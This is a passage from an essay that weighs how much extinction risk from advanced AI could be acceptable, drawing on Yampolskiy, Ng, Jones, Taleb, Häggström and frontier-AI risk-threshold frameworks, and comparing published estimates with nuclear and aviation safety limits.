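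The tolerable level of risk depends on what a society values and on what engineers can achieve at a reasonable cost, so ISO/IEC calls for reviewing it when technology improves. By this definition, Ng is right to call aircraft safe. But a risk that people accept when one aircraft could be lost is not necessarily acceptable when everyone could die.

### The demand for perfect safety

Roman Yampolskiy's case against advanced AI depends on a very strict threshold:

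1. Nobody can fully control advanced AI.
2. Developers can therefore make it safer, but never perfectly safe.
3. Where humanity's existence is at stake, anything less than perfect safety is not enough.
4. Therefore advanced AI cannot be safe enough.

Yampolskiy is probably right that AI will never be perfectly safe, since nothing else is, but his demand for perfection is the weak point in his argument. He writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is true of the outcome, because humanity cannot go partly extinct, but the probability of extinction can still be higher or lower. A revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers and a lottery with one fatal ticket in a billion could both kill a player, but the revolver is far more dangerous.

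Even people who think AI development is far too dangerous reject a standard of zero risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He puts the chance from crossing a street above one in 10³⁰, and says an AI model with a risk that low would hardly be worth worrying about.

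Doing without AI would fail the test too, because people could still die out in a pandemic that AI might have stopped. If building AI and not building it both fail the test, the test can't help anyone choose between them.

Yampolskiy could make a weaker claim, that the acceptable probability of extinction is extremely small and that developers cannot show the risk from AI is below that level. That would be a much better argument, but he would have to give a figure for the acceptable probability.

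### Dangers that AI might reduce

Ng told the Senate that AI is a critical part of the response to climate change and pandemics, and in the lecture he adds asteroids to the list. Anyone who restricts AI because it might cause a catastrophe should therefore also count the catastrophes it might prevent.

AI can lower other extinction risks only by as much as those risks add up to. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out this century from causes other than AI, and AI would halve it. AI then improves humanity's chances only if its own risk is below about 0.5 per cent. Even if AI removed all the other risks, a risk from AI above 1 per cent would leave humanity more likely to die out than it would be without AI.

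The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, partly because so much else threatens humanity. If survival is all that counts, this makes sense only if AI would reduce the other dangers by at least two percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed in 2020 that an asteroid or comet has about a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, so even eliminating that danger would offset almost none of a 1 or 2 per cent risk from AI. If Ng's illustrative figure of one in ten million for AI is right, though, cutting the danger from asteroids by a fifth would be enough to justify AI.

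Ng's argument also treats AI as a single thing. He mentions ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps researchers understand weather and climate. Few people fear that a weather model will take over the world, so a government could encourage such tools while delaying the systems they do fear. More capable systems might find vaccines faster, but they might also help someone design a pathogen.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, also rejects shutting AI down. He argues in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. This overstates his case, since someone can value those benefits highly but survival more. He also calls the catastrophe "highly uncertain", which is not very reassuring, because the risk could be higher than expected as well as lower. His alternatives are more persuasive. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most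 potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics would make extinction harder for either AI or people to cause.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. He imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year it runs, about five times the usual US growth rate, but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. He describes the 1 per cent figure as "completely made up".

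To compare growth with survival, he values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, running the system for another year costs 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should run it. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and they should switch it off at once.

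They should eventually stop at a risk of 1 per cent as well, because people value extra money less and staying alive more as they get richer. In the model, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
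|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly: each doubling adds the same amount of well-being | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster: well-being approaches a ceiling | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

These are all fairly ordinary assumptions in economics, yet one of them implies that a one in three chance of extinction is worth taking, and doubling the yearly risk makes it best to stop immediately. Jones doesn't claim to have an exact answer. His model does show that if there is a limit to how much good wealth can do people, even infinite wealth would not by itself justify a large risk.

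Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. If someone expected to live 40 more years and AI could raise that to 80, accepting a 50 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange would leave their average remaining life unchanged. But my example would be a misleading guide to policy, because it counts only people already alive, and many of them also care whether anyone lives after them.

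Weighing costs against benefits can support very expensive precautions. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million or so at which US agencies value an average life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP every year was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3 per cent.

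### Losses that cannot be averaged

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that weighing harms against benefits does not work when the loss could be total. They call such a loss *ruin*.

Suppose a gambler has a 95 per cent chance in each round of increasing his money by a fifth, and a 5 per cent chance of losing all of it. On average, a round increases his money by 14 per cent. After 50 rounds, a large group of such gamblers would have about 700 times their original money on average, but 92 per cent would have nothing. The average would matter to an investor with a share in every gambler's winnings, but humanity is more like a single gambler.

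Taleb and colleagues' argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Most harm stays in one place, and people can recover from it. Some harm spreads through connected systems and is irreversible.
2. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is effectively infinite, and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain.
3. People who keep taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined.
4. Evidence of ruin arrives too late for anyone to act on it.
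5. Therefore anyone who proposes an action suspected of carrying such a risk must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" argues for severe restrictions on genetically modified crops and treats the possible harm from nuclear energy as more limited. An AI agent that could copy itself across the internet seems to fit the paper's description of harm that spreads.

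Their point about repetition holds even if the loss is finite. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Over a thousand years it is about 63 per cent. Häggström gives a similar warning about Aaronson's 2 per cent. If developers accepted that risk for each new model, and each model really carried it, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

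But extinction is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the 0.1 per cent halved every decade, as the risk of flying has, the chance of extinction ever happening would be about 2 per cent. A sensible threshold for AI would therefore limit the total risk over time as well as the risk from each model.

### Objections to the strict rule

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule only to harm that is both global and irreversible, in reply to critics who say such rules forbid too much. They also treat some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived natural variations for billions of years. This lets people go on crossing the street, but it also brings back a threshold below which risks can be ignored.

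Treating extinction as an infinite loss creates a more serious problem. If building AI and not building it both carry some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Choosing the option with the lower chance of extinction would solve this, but it requires estimating the probabilities after all.

Häggström has doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, even when the losses are finite. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves very serious weight, but he would not forbid the risk on that basis alone. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever live, a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh almost any benefit, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness was enough reason to believe in God.

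The rule also gives little weight to a good safety record. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the 1990s without a global disaster, but Taleb and colleagues hold that past survival is not a valid argument against ruin. They have a point, because a record without disasters is weak evidence that a very rare one won't happen. But if experience cannot count, a developer can show that AI is safe only by theory, and nobody has a theory of AI good enough for that.

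A precaution can create new dangers, and ISO/IEC warns against reducing one risk in a way that produces another intolerable one. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Such a ban could make matters worse if careful developers obeyed it while careless ones abroad carried on. That possibility is a reason to seek international agreement, but it doesn't show that the risk from superintelligence is acceptable.

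### Who may accept the risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers if he can jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. They would refuse, but they have a choice, as do people who board an aircraft. AI companies have not asked eight billion people whether they accept a risk of extinction.

Patients can refuse medical treatment. Applying the same rule to AI would give every person on Earth a veto, which would stop almost any large project. Without a veto, some people would face a risk they had not agreed to. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be fairer than leaving the decision to companies, although an American election would give no say to people in Kenya, who would also die if AI caused human extinction.

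*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers regulators the most legitimate choice to set a limit on risk, and notes that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after they see the estimate. A limit fixed in advance would prevent this, but it would also give companies more reason to produce low estimates. Someone independent should therefore both set the limit and check the estimate.

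### Limits in numbers

Other industries have such limits. The limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. For a British nuclear plant, Koessler and colleagues report that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

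AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but under the agreement they could define those thresholds by what a model can do. With such a *capability threshold*, a company might add safeguards once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Staff would then know when to take more care, but not how much danger is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

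*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the most common approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The developer's limits were vague, and it had none for misalignment.

Many developers instead ask how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the twentieth would be nearly seven times as risky as the starting point.

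Individuals have been more willing to name figures. Besides Aaronson's 2 per cent, a commenter on *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?* would accept about a one in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series. If one such model came out each year, everyone's yearly risk of death from AI would be at the British limit for a nuclear plant, and if various companies released ten a year, it would be ten times the limit.

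The same limits can be applied to the estimates of AI risk described earlier, spread evenly over the years they cover.

| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Compared with the British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | more than 1 in 100 | at least 100 times the "unacceptable" limit |
| Carlsmith and Greenblatt combined: 1.4% by 2070 | about 1 in 3,500 | about three times the "unacceptable" limit |
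| Sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project: 0.12% by 2100 | about 1 in 64,000 | between the two limits |
| Ng: one in ten million over a century | 1 in a billion | a thousandth of the "broadly acceptable" limit |

The comparison favours AI, because the nuclear limits cover one person's risk from one plant, and a limit on the risk of killing everyone at once should presumably be stricter. The sceptics' figure also includes catastrophes that people survive. Even so, the estimates differ so much that making the limits ten times stricter or looser would not change whether Hubinger's figure or Ng's falls within them. Hubinger and Ng disagree far more about how dangerous AI is than they need to about how much danger is acceptable.

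A limit is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want developers to calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced system. They follow the example of Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after putting the chance of a runaway explosion in the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. AI developers have no theory comparable to the known physics that Compton's colleagues could use, and even those colleagues' report called for further work, according to Häggström.

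Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk limits indirectly for now. A regulator would choose a limit, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a biological attack. Researchers would work out which abilities could push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Companies would then test their models for those abilities. The result would still depend on uncertain estimates, but companies would have to say what their capability thresholds were supposed to achieve.
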